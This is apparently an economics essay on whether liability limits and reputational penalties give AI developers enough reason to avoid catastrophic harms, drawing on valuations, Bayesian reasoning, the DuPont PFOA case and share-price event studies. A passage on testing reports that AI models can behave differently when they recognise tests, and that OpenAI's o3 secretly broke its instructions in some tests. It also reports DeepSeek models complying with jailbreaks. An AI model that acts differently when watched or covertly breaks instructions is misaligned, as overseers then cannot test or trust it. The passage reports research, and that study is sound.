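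The caps in Anthropic's terms do not bind third parties. A hospital that never agreed to those terms could sue for the full cost of an attack carried out with the company's model, though it would have to prove its case without a contract.

Sellers reports that some of Anthropic's contracts include indemnities with no cap, which increase what the company might owe. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages, so if a publisher sues a company for using text that Claude wrote, Anthropic may have to pay. Software companies mostly give indemnities for copyright and patent claims, and those would do little for the victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic.

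Subsidiaries can protect a group's other assets from a court, as in the earlier example. This matters most for Alphabet and SpaceX, which own many businesses. It matters less for Anthropic. Its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for example, are a contract with Anthropic, PBC, the company whose shares trade on the stock market.

Lenders can reduce what victims collect even when a court can reach every asset. A secured lender has a claim on particular property, such as a building or a set of chips, and in a bankruptcy it is paid first from the value of that property. Suppose a failed developer has $400 billion left and owes $100 billion to secured lenders, $300 billion to suppliers and $3 trillion to victims. The lenders receive their $100 billion, and the suppliers and victims share the remaining $300 billion in proportion to their claims. Victims get about 9 cents for each dollar they are owed.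 Tully reports that Anthropic has begun to buy some of its own chips instead of renting them. If it borrows against those chips, the lenders will have first claim on them.

Creditors leave the victims worse off and make a lawsuit less likely to be worth bringing. They do not protect the owners, who have lost everything by this point.

### Putting a price on the harms

Past cyberattacks have cost far less than the largest developers are worth. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. A much larger attack is possible. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system. They estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average of three versions of the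 attack that ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

The $16 trillion estimate that Friedman uses for a pandemic comes from *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020), and covers only the United States. Lost output accounts for $7.6 trillion, and 625,000 expected deaths, valued at $7 million each, account for $4.4 trillion. Most of the remainder is lasting damage to people's physical and mental health. The lost output alone, which doesn't depend on putting a price on death, is more than four times Anthropic's value and more than twice Alphabet's.

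American officials price deaths with a figure called the value of a statistical life when deciding, for instance, whether a safer road is worth building. The US Department of Transportation set it at $13.7 million for 2024. Economists estimate it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average. At that price, 10,000 deaths are a loss of $137 billion, and the million deaths in Weil's example are a loss of $13.7 trillion.

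Each entry in the table is the harm divided by the value of the company. An entry above 1 means the harm is more than the owners could lose.

| Harm | Size | OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) | Anthropic ($1.75 trillion) | SpaceX ($1.9 trillion) | Alphabet ($3.3 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack like NotPetya | $10 billion | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 deaths | $137 billion | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
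| Attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| One million deaths | $13.7 trillion | 11 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Pandemic like COVID-19, US costs only | $16 trillion | 12.8 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

AI did not cause NotPetya or the coronavirus, and the payments attack is hypothetical. The table shows how much such events would cost if an AI system caused them, but not how likely that is. It also excludes the worst case, extinction. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny risks to individuals, so multiplying it by the world's population would not give a meaningful price for extinction.

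### What the largest developers could pay for

All four companies could pay for a repeat of NotPetya. Anthropic could do so from its cash and have at least $200 billion left. It could probably also pay the $137 billion for 10,000 deaths, but that would use up more than half of its cash, and it would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions.

Whether Anthropic could pay for harm between roughly $250 billion and its full value depends on what happens to its business. It would have to persuade investors to put in new money just after its product had caused a disaster. A court could also give the victims shares, but those would be worth little if the customers had gone. None of the four companies could pay for the $3.5 trillion cyberattack, though Alphabet comes close on paper, and none could pay for a pandemic or a million deaths. Anthropic's owners would bear at most 11 cents of each dollar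 of harm from the pandemic in the table, and Alphabet's at most 21 cents.

At $13.7 million per death, a disaster would reach the ceiling at about 91,000 deaths for OpenAI, 128,000 for Anthropic and 241,000 for Alphabet. Courts usually award less per death, because in most American states a family can recover the income and companionship it has lost, but not the value of the life to the person who died. The US government's fund for families of people killed on 11 September 2001 paid an average of about $2 million per death. At that rate, a disaster that killed 100,000 people would cost Anthropic $200 billion in damages, which is well below its ceiling and less than a sixth of the harm's official value of $1.37 trillion.

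### Whether trillion-dollar valuations solve the problem

When Ball imagined a $5 trillion cyberattack, he took Anthropic to be worth $800 billion. It is now worth $2.2 trillion, so its owners have almost three times as much to lose, and any precaution that makes such an attack less likely is worth almost three times as much to them. They would bear up to 44 cents of each dollar of harm instead of 16. An optimist could fairly say that the largest developers have become rich enough for the threat of ruin to motivate a great deal of safety work.

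Even with this increase, the ceiling is below the worst harms. Apple, first on Kommersant's list of the world's most valuable companies, was worth $5.1 trillion. If Anthropic grew that large, its owners would still bear only 32 cents of each dollar of the estimated harm from such a pandemic.

Possible harms may grow along with valuations. Investors value AI companies highly because they expect AI systems to do much more of the world's work, including writing software and running other companies' operations. A system that can do this could also do more damage if it failed or if a criminal took control of it. Nobody has measured whether the possible harm is growing faster or slower than the companies' value, so a higher share price on its own does not show that the gap between them has narrowed.

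A high valuation is also least dependable when victims need compensation. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, investors would probably expect stricter laws and fewer customers for every developer, and the whole industry could lose value at once. Share prices after past disasters give some idea of how far it could fall. A company worth $2.2 trillion the day before a catastrophe could be worth a small fraction of that by the time a court ordered it to pay.

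### Small developers and open-weight models

A small developer reaches its ceiling at a much lower level of harm. Suppose a start-up worth $500 million builds a tool for finding security holes in software, and each year there is a 1% chance that criminals use it in an attack as costly as NotPetya. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 million, or 5 cents for each dollar of harm. Anthropic's owners could in principle bear the full cost of the same attack. The start-up would reach its ceiling at 37 deaths.

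Small developers usually have less capable systems, so the worst harm those systems could cause may also be smaller. But a start-up can build its product on a large developer's model and get most of that model's abilities. Victims might then sue the large developer as well, which would give it a reason to check what its customers build. That check disappears if the start-up downloads a model and runs it itself.

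Some models of this kind are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run or change it. Many people download these models for free, so the publisher loses no revenue if they stop using them. Publishers also often use standard software licences, such as the MIT licence, that disclaim liability to users. Victims who never accepted the licence could still sue, but they would have to show which model the attacker used and that the publisher was responsible for what it did after others had altered it.

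For a large publisher, this difficulty may weaken the incentive more than the ceiling does. Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion publishes a model with the same 1% yearly chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, and victims could trace the harm to the company and win in court only one time in five. If its reputation suffered only when victims won, the owners' expected loss would fall from $17.5 billion to $3.5 billion a year. A foreign publisher may have even less to fear from an American court, which could struggle to collect if the company has few assets in the United States. A university or a group of volunteers may have almost nothing to collect.

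An open-weight model is also harder to contain, because its publisher cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off when something goes wrong. The publisher of an open-weight model therefore has to take most precautions, such as testing the model or removing dangerous knowledge from it, before release.

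## Why rare and delayed failures barely move reputations beforehand

As in Weil's example, outsiders may see little difference between a careful developer and a careless one until a catastrophe happens. Simple arithmetic shows how long a clean record must be to distinguish the two.

### What observers learn from a clean record

Suppose an AI developer is either careful, with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year, or careless, with a 2% chance. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they start with even odds. Three years then pass without a catastrophe.

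Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of evidence, compares how likely the evidence would be if the company were careful and if it were careless. A careful developer gets through three years without a catastrophe 99.7% of the time, and a careless one does so 94.1% of the time. Three years without a catastrophe therefore multiply the odds that the company is careless by about 0.944, which lowers the probability from 50% to 48.6%.

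After n years without a catastrophe, the odds that a developer is careless are (0.98/0.999)ⁿ to 1. Observers would need about 114 such years to lower the probability from 50% to 10%. A catastrophe is twenty times as likely from a careless developer, so a single one would raise the probability from 50% to 95% at once, and nearly all of the change in reputation comes after the harm.

Surgeons have a similar problem judging the risk of complications they have never had. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned doctors about reports of keyhole operations with no deaths or injuries, and recommended a shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not gone wrong in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a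 bile duct can rule out a risk much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

The rule comes from finding the risk of failure per trial, p, at which a perfect record would have a 1 in 20 chance. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues give this shortcut for more than 30 trials. The table uses the exact formula, which also works for fewer.

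| Clean years | Probability that the developer is careless | Chance that a careless developer gets this far | 95% upper limit on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48.6% | 94% | 63% |
| 10 | 45% | 82% | 26% |
| 30 | 36% | 55% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 28% | 36% | 5.8% |
| 114 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |

The last column gives an upper limit, which is a poor estimate of the risk. Three clean years don't show that a developer has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe in the fourth. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that basing later decisions on such limits for the sake of caution can make those decisions worse, and that analysts should use everything else they know about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism. The even odds and two rates in the example are a crude version of such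 knowledge. With them, three clean years lower the estimated risk for the following year from 1.05% to 1.02%.

### Why the careful developer earns no premium

Suppose a business customer would lose $1 million if a catastrophe forced its AI supplier to shut down. The expected loss is $1,000 a year with a careful supplier and $20,000 with a careless one, so a customer who knew which was which would pay up to $19,000 a year more for the careful one. If the extra precautions cost $12,000 per customer, both sides would gain from the deal.

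But the customer sees two companies with the same clean record. It expects to lose $10,500 a year with either company at the start and $10,226 after three clean years, so the record is worth $274 a year to the customer, and the careless developer can charge for it too. The careless developer can also undercut its rival by up to $12,000. The careful one must then absorb the cost of its precautions, drop them or lose the customer. Klein and Leffler's steady margin does not keep a company honest here, because a company that cheats earns a larger margin and keeps it for decades, on average.

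The careful developer can also lose customers because of what its rivals do. Trout discusses a possible "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 American nuclear accident, that would damage the whole industry's reputation. With four careless rivals, the yearly chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 7.8%, compared with 0.1% for the careful developer. If customers cannot tell the companies apart, they may leave all of them. A company that expects this has less reason to invest in its reputation.

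### Fund managers who hide the risk of a crash

Investors also have to judge a fund manager's ability from past results. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using their past returns alone. An earlier version of the paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), illustrates the problem with an invented manager, Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by at least 10% a year.

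Oz, a fund manager, sells 111 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per contract. Oz puts the proceeds and the investors' money, $111 million in all, into Treasury bills that pay 4%. Nine times out of ten, the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with about $115.5 million. One time in ten, Oz has to pay out $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without having to pay out, and can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over that time.

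A manager can fake any level of performance this way. To look 3% better than the market for a year, an unskilled manager takes a fair bet that multiplies the fund by 1.03 with probability 1/1.03 and otherwise loses everything. A manager who repeats the bet every year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years without being found out, and a 55% chance of lasting twenty. The chance of lasting ten years falls to 39% for a manager who fakes an extra 10% a year.

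Penalties do not solve the problem. Suppose every manager must set aside $10 million and forfeit it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can earn an extra 3% a year could have earned an extra $3.44 million on that money over ten years, so running the fund is worthwhile only if the fees exceed that amount. An unskilled manager has a 74.4% chance of collecting the fees and a 25.6% chance of losing the $10 million, so he also needs fees above $3.44 million. A penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers therefore deters skilled ones too. Foster and Young found that postponing bonuses or clawing them back would also fail unless investors could see what managers were buying and selling.

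Real hedge funds take risks of this general kind. Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2016), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, examined funds' holdings and found that exposure to rare, severe losses helped explain why some funds earned more than others. This does not show that the managers meant to deceive anyone, but Foster and Young's argument does not require deception. A manager who sincerely but wrongly believes in a strategy can produce the same record as a con artist. A careless AI developer may likewise believe that it is careful.

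The comparison with AI is closest in what outsiders can see. A developer that saves $5 billion a year on safety reports higher profits or releases its models sooner, and its record looks like good management until the catastrophe. It may even keep this up for longer than a fund manager could. Oz has to offer the buyers of his contracts fair odds, so he can fake a higher return only by accepting a higher chance of a crash. Nobody charges the developer a fair price for the risk it imposes on strangers, so it could save a great deal of money while running a risk of only 2% a year. At that rate, it would have an 82% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe.

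The comparison is weaker on motives. Oz gambles with other people's money and can open a new fund under another name the next year, while the owners of an AI company could lose the whole company.

### When customers hear only bad news

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) examines how this affects a company's reasons to invest. In the model, a company's product is either high or low quality, and customers cannot see which. The company's reputation is the probability customers assign to the product being high quality, and the price they pay matches it. Quality lasts for a while and then comes up for renewal, when it becomes high if the company has been investing and low otherwise. The company invests when the rate at which quality comes up for renewal, multiplied by the extra value of having high quality, exceeds the cost of investing.

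A company's incentive to invest in quality depends on the kind of news its customers receive. In some businesses, customers learn from breakthroughs, such as a biotech company's successful trial. A company with a poor reputation then has the most to gain and works hardest. In other businesses, customers learn only from breakdowns, such as exploding laptop batteries. High quality then protects a company's existing reputation, so it is worth most to companies with a good one. These companies invest while those with bad reputations give up, and the gap between them widens. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to evidence from eBay, where sellers who had received one piece of negative feedback became more likely to receive another.

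Catastrophic risk from AI is close to the case where customers hear only bad news, because nobody observes a catastrophe that a developer prevented. In this case, the model predicts that the most respected developers have the strongest reasons to be careful, which gives some support to optimists. But the strength of those reasons depends on how often breakdowns happen. If a company would lose $100 billion in a breakdown, and low-quality companies have one every other year, high quality protects it from an expected loss of $50 billion a year. If they have one every fifty years, the figure is $2 billion. The model also has many possible outcomes in the bad-news case, because a company that customers expect to cut corners has little reason to prove them wrong.

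A long clean record is also less informative when a developer's level of care can change. AI developers replace their models every few months, and their managers and safety teams change too. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that such a change resets the developer's level of care, leaving it careful or careless with equal probability. Observers then have to discount the older years, and the probability that the developer is careless never falls below about 48%, however long the clean record lasts. The 114 years in the first example applied to a company that never changed.

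### Penalties that arrive years later

Some harms take years to appear or to trace. Thieves might use a model's weights long after stealing them, or a flaw in code that a model wrote might go unnoticed in a hospital's software. The developer's reputation may eventually suffer, but a penalty in the distant future affects today's decisions less than an immediate one would.

Companies compare money at different dates by discounting it. If a company could earn 10% a year on its money, a dollar it must pay in 15 years costs 1/1.1¹⁵ dollars today, or about 24 cents. The owners of the $1.75 trillion company in the main example would pay up to $8.75 billion a year to halve the probability of a catastrophe. If they expected any loss of the company to come 15 years after the decision that led to the catastrophe, they would pay at most $2.1 billion a year.

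Society also discounts future harm, so delay alone need not distort the decision. The distortion comes from the difference between society's discount rate and the owners'. At 3%, a rate governments have often used, a dollar of harm in 15 years is valued at 64 cents today, and halving the probability is still worth $32 billion a year to society. The owners' stake falls from 17.5 cents to 6.5 cents for each dollar of harm.

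Delay also weakens the incentive for individual decision-makers to take precautions. An executive who expects to stay for five years and whose bonus depends on this year's profit bears the cost of a precaution now, but may have retired long before it would prevent a failure.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

Internal documents from DuPont, an American chemical company, give an unusually full view of such a decision. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a West Virginia plant for six decades, and by 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the surrounding air, ground and water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used the documents, which came out in lawsuits, to reconstruct what managers knew and what each option would have cost.

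DuPont's scientists knew by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, they knew that it did not break down and that it built up in the human body. In 1981, after a study by its supplier, 3M, found eye and nostril defects in rats, DuPont monitored seven workers who had been pregnant while working with PFOA. Two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby. In 1984, employees quietly collected tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant and found PFOA in it.

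Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it and burn the waste, or carry on as before. They carried on, and production more than doubled.

Shapira and Zingales estimated the value of each option in 1984 dollars. The profits from using PFOA were worth about $1.1 billion. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total. Carrying on without one caused at least $369 million in harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts and excluding environmental damage. If the incinerator had prevented most of this harm, it would have saved society up to about $20 for every dollar it cost.

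DuPont eventually paid or committed more than $1.1 billion. It settled a class action in 2005 for a reported $107 million, agreed to fund a health study and medical monitoring valued at about $350 million, paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for failing to disclose information, and in 2017 settled some 3,500 personal lawsuits for $670 million. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8%, the interest rate on Treasury bills at the time, these sums were worth about $100 million.

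If DuPont's managers cared only about shareholders, they would have bought the incinerator only if they thought the chance of having to pay was above 19%, since 19% of $100 million is about $19 million. The delay would have mattered even more if DuPont had paid a single sum of $1 billion in 2017. That sum would have been worth about $46 million in 1984, so the managers could have accepted a 41% chance of paying it.

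Shapira and Zingales think the managers would have put the chance well below 19%, because the lawsuits succeeded through a run of luck. The farmer who first sued, after his cattle died, found his lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. Bilott normally defended chemical companies, so he knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had recently allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers used $70 million of the settlement to pay residents for blood tests and interviews, and the resulting study of 65,000 people linked PFOA to disease. Even if four such events were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

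This last calculation is weaker than the rest because it gives the chance of only one route to discovery, and other routes might have worked if that one had failed. The evidence about what managers expected to pay is also mixed. Shapira and Zingales rely on an internal description of PFOA as the company's "number one legal issue", but they date it to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. A memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of exposure, but it left out some of the worst findings. Shapira and Zingales also set the reputational penalty at zero to find the 19% threshold. If the managers had also expected a reputational loss of $100 million in 1984 dollars, the threshold would have been 9.4%.

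Delay and the hope of escaping detection were enough to make an $18.8 million precaution look like a poor investment to DuPont, even though it was a rich company with a good reputation. The limit on penalties had little to do with this decision, because DuPont could afford everything it eventually paid.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

People living near the plant could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of, and DuPont worked to keep them from learning about it. One of its lawyers held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. When scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects, executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued". In 1994, the company numbered the copies of a memo on the subject and had recipients return them for shredding. Chemical companies also commonly offered larger settlements to victims who agreed to keep quiet, which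 left other victims uninformed.

Regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA could restrict them only with evidence of a substantial risk. That evidence would normally have to come from the manufacturer, which had a strong incentive not to look for it. DuPont had set a safety guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in the community's water, but raised it to 150 when tests found higher levels. It also hired former senior EPA officials to handle its dealings with the agency.

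Shapira and Zingales argue that reputation deters pollution only if somebody finds the damaging information, spreads it and persuades others that it is true, and enough customers, employees or investors then care. In West Virginia, the process stalled at every stage. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising and attacked the people who sued. Neighbours shunned the farmer's family at church. A journal accepted a paper on PFOA's effects and then withdrew it, although Shapira and Zingales could not confirm that DuPont was involved.

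DuPont's executives and directors had little reason to fear for their own reputations. By 2003, when the national press first paid close attention, 19 of the 29 people who had been on the company's board in 1984 had died or retired. Of the executives who appear in the internal documents, searches of news archives found only the chief medical officer, whose department had favoured stopping. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability.

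PFOA caused harm steadily over decades, so the case is better evidence about delayed harms than about rare disasters. DuPont's managers also knew things about PFOA that the public did not, whereas an AI developer may not know how dangerous its own system is. In that case, there may be no incriminating memo for a court to find.

### Tests, incident reports and whistleblowers

Someone who defends reputation as a deterrent can object that observers can judge a company by its behavior before any catastrophe happens. Independent testers can examine its models, regulators can collect reports of smaller incidents, and employees can speak up.

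In principle, such signals can be far more informative than a clean record. Suppose outside testers would fail 60% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones. If a developer initially had a 50% probability of being careless, a single pass would lower it to 31%, as much as 42 years without a catastrophe would, and a single fail would raise it from 50% to 86%.

These figures assume that developers do not prepare for the test. If careless developers prepared and only 15% of them failed, a pass would lower the probability to 48.6%, which is no better than three clean years. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop secretly breaking its instructions. In their tests, the rate of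 this behaviour fell from 13% to 0.4%, but they could not rule out that part of the fall came from the model recognising the tests.

Rare failures are harder still to test for. If a developer tries a million random requests and gets no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million for the rate of dangerous answers. At that rate, a system that handles a billion similar requests could give 3,000 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each request was to produce a dangerous answer, even when the probability was tiny, instead of counting dangerous answers. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more requests, so they could forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

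This progress means that a clean test can provide more information than the rule of three suggests. But the method forecasts only behaviour that the testers thought to look for, in requests like the ones they tried. It does not estimate the chance that a dangerous answer leads to a catastrophe, which also depends on who receives the answer and what safeguards exist elsewhere.

Incident reports are an unreliable guide to how careful a company is, because the companies that cause the incidents usually write the reports. Suppose a careless developer has a 40% yearly chance of a near miss, meaning an event that did little harm but came from a failure that could have done far more, and a careful developer has a 10% chance. If observers heard about every near miss, three years without one would lower the probability that a developer is careless from 50% to 23%. But suppose the careful developer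 reports 90% of its near misses and the careless one only 20%. Observers will hear of a near miss in 9% of years from the careful developer and 8% from the careless one. A published report is then slight evidence that a company is careful, and customers who punished every report would punish the careful developer slightly more often because it reports more honestly.

Companies can hold back a lot of information about risks, as the EPA found in 1991 when it gave chemical companies a limited period to report old information without facing full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

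California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, generally within 15 days. These reports may help the government spot a pattern, but they affect reputations much less, because the law exempts them from public records requests and has the agency publish only anonymous summaries. Customers who read the summaries can't tell which developers had the incidents.

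Employees see a company's habits directly, so a warning from inside can be more useful than a test result. Bilott found out about PFOA only because 3M announced that it would stop making the chemical. It made the announcement after one of its employees took concerns to the regulator. Dozens of people at DuPont also knew about the dangers, but none did the same. "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family," one later said. Shapira and Zingales propose paying people who report pollution. American law already rewards people who expose fraud against the government, who can receive 15% of what the wrongdoer pays. SB 53 protects some AI employees from retaliation but offers no reward, and staff who own shares in their employer stand to lose money if their warning damages it.

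### Whether customers act on warnings

Even a clear warning affects a company's reputation only if people change what they do. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it refused none of them. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a newer version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by almost 1,000% since January. Several governments had banned DeepSeek's app from official devices by then, but mainly because they worried about where users' data would go.

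Free downloads are a weak test, because people who want a cheap and capable model may not care whether it refuses criminals. A large buyer with its own security experts might care more. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This very visible failure of control did not stop the deal, although the department had probably settled the terms before the posts appeared, and offensive posts are a poor guide to catastrophic risk.

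Better information would make some customers choose more carefully, but mainly to protect themselves. The customer in the earlier example would lose $1 million if its supplier had a catastrophe. If perfect tests revealed which developers were careful, 100,000 such customers would together pay a careful developer up to $1.9 billion a year more for its lower risk. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, that lower risk would be worth $190 billion a year to society, so the customers would pay for at most 1% of its value.

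## How much value companies lost after disasters and AI incidents

If customers act mainly to protect themselves, a company should lose more when it harms its customers than when it harms strangers. Share prices offer a way to check this, because they usually fall as soon as investors expect a company to earn less.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates what news cost a company by comparing its share return with the return expected without the news. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied a standard version to British companies that had broken financial rules. For each company, they used 260 days of share prices from before the announcement to estimate how closely its shares followed the stock market. This gives the expected return for any later day:

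expected return = α + β × market return.

Beta (β) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, and alpha (α) is its average daily drift. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Armour and colleagues added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement through the day after.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero. A regulator announces that the company misled its customers, fines it $1 billion and orders it to pay them $800 million. The market falls by 1% that day and the company's shares fall by 6%. The expected return was −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.8%, a loss of $4.8 billion. The fine and compensation account for $1.8 billion of this, and the remaining $3 billion is the estimated reputational penalty. If the company also had to pay for repairs, such as replacing a faulty product, a researcher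 would subtract that cost too.

The reputational penalty is whatever loss is left over after the other estimates are subtracted, so any error in those estimates changes it. If investors also expected the company to lose $2 billion in private lawsuits, the true penalty would be $1 billion. If rumours had already lowered the share price by 2% in the weeks before, the true penalty would be about $5 billion. A company that has to give up a lucrative practice will lose those profits even if everybody trusts it as much as before. Other news may come out on the same day, and investors may misjudge how customers will react.

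The method fails altogether when damages exceed the company's value. If the same company faced $300 billion in damages, its shares could still lose no more than $100 billion. Subtracting the damages from that loss would give a reputational penalty of minus $200 billion, which makes no sense. Nobody could tell from the share price whether customers would have left as well.

### Fines for harming customers and fines for harming strangers

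In the United States, news of misconduct tends to come out over several years, as regulators open an investigation, bring charges and agree on a fine, and investors then sue. Each announcement moves the share price a little, and researchers have to guess which movements to count. British regulators used to publish nothing until a case was over, and then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. British investors also rarely sue. Armour and colleagues could therefore measure the whole share price reaction at once.

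They started with all 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They dropped 28 cases in which the news had come out early, 7 that did not state the compensation, 3 in which the company had changed owners and 5 that coincided with other news. In 26 of the remaining 40 cases, the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to check clients for money laundering or by trading to move a market price.

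The table gives the average effects as a percentage of the company's value.

| | All 40 cases | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | none |
| Reputational loss | 1.41% | 2.31% | none (a gain of 0.43%) |

Reputational losses averaged about nine times the fines, or about five times fines and compensation together. All of the reputational loss came from cases in which the victims were customers or investors. Companies that harmed third parties paid slightly larger fines relative to their size, but their shares rose slightly, by an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. Armour and colleagues suggest that some investors may have been relieved to learn that the company had not cheated its own customers.

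The companies might have lost value because they had to stop profitable practices. To check, Armour and colleagues separated misconduct that had clearly made money, such as misleading advertising, from misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect confidential data. The profitable misconduct did not lead to significantly larger losses, which suggests that lost trust was the main cause. They mention that Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2015) found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of lawsuits, perhaps because many of the suits were about less serious matters.

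If a $1.75 trillion AI developer lost the same 2.31% for mistreating its customers, its reputational penalty would be about $40 billion. That is probably too high, since larger companies in the sample generally lost a smaller share of their value. The estimate for an equivalent offence against strangers would be zero.

Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small loss, and the offences were undramatic. A bank that files its transaction reports late has no visible victims. A company that caused thousands of deaths would anger many more people, including customers who had never considered whether to keep buying from it.

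### What polluters lost

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, measured companies' share returns over the two days around the first press report of each violation. A summary of the paper by Mirova, an asset manager, describes the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known fines for 148 of them.

The companies lost a significant amount of value, but the loss was about equal to what they had to pay in fines, damages and cleanup costs. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law and very little by damage to their reputations.

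Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the original analysis and got the same result. When they applied the method to more recent violations, share prices fell by less than in the earlier period, and the average reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. Public concern about the environment had not produced a measurable penalty from customers. DuPont similarly had little to fear from its customers when its factory polluted its neighbours' water, since its pans still worked as advertised.

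Both results have a simple explanation. The victims of pollution, like the pedestrians hit by the pizzeria's drivers, are mostly strangers with no business to withdraw, and pollution does not make a factory's products any worse. A customer who switches suppliers has to pay for the change and gains only the satisfaction of punishing a polluter. When a bank cheats its depositors, by contrast, other depositors learn that their own money may be at risk.

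Some customers boycott companies that harm strangers, and some engineers refuse to work for them. Lenders may charge a polluter more because they expect it to face larger fines. These reactions would all lower the share price, so the event studies already include their effects, which were on average too small to detect.

### Which AI catastrophes would fall on customers

The victims of the AI disasters that people worry about most would mainly be strangers to the developer. They would include people who catch a disease that terrorists engineered with a model's help, and households that lose power when criminals use a model to attack the grid. If a foreign government steals a model and uses it as a weapon, the victims may live in a country where the developer sells nothing.

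Other disasters would first hurt the businesses that pay the developer. A popular coding agent might write the same security flaw into thousands of companies' software, or a model that many banks use to approve payments might fail for a week. The British evidence suggests that investors would react strongly to such disasters.

Many harms to third parties would also harm a customer of the developer. If a hospital's AI system gives patients the wrong doses, the patients have no contract with the developer, but they can sue the hospital. The hospital then has a financial reason to change suppliers, as long as it can tell which system was at fault. No one is in the hospital's position between a developer and the victims of an engineered disease.

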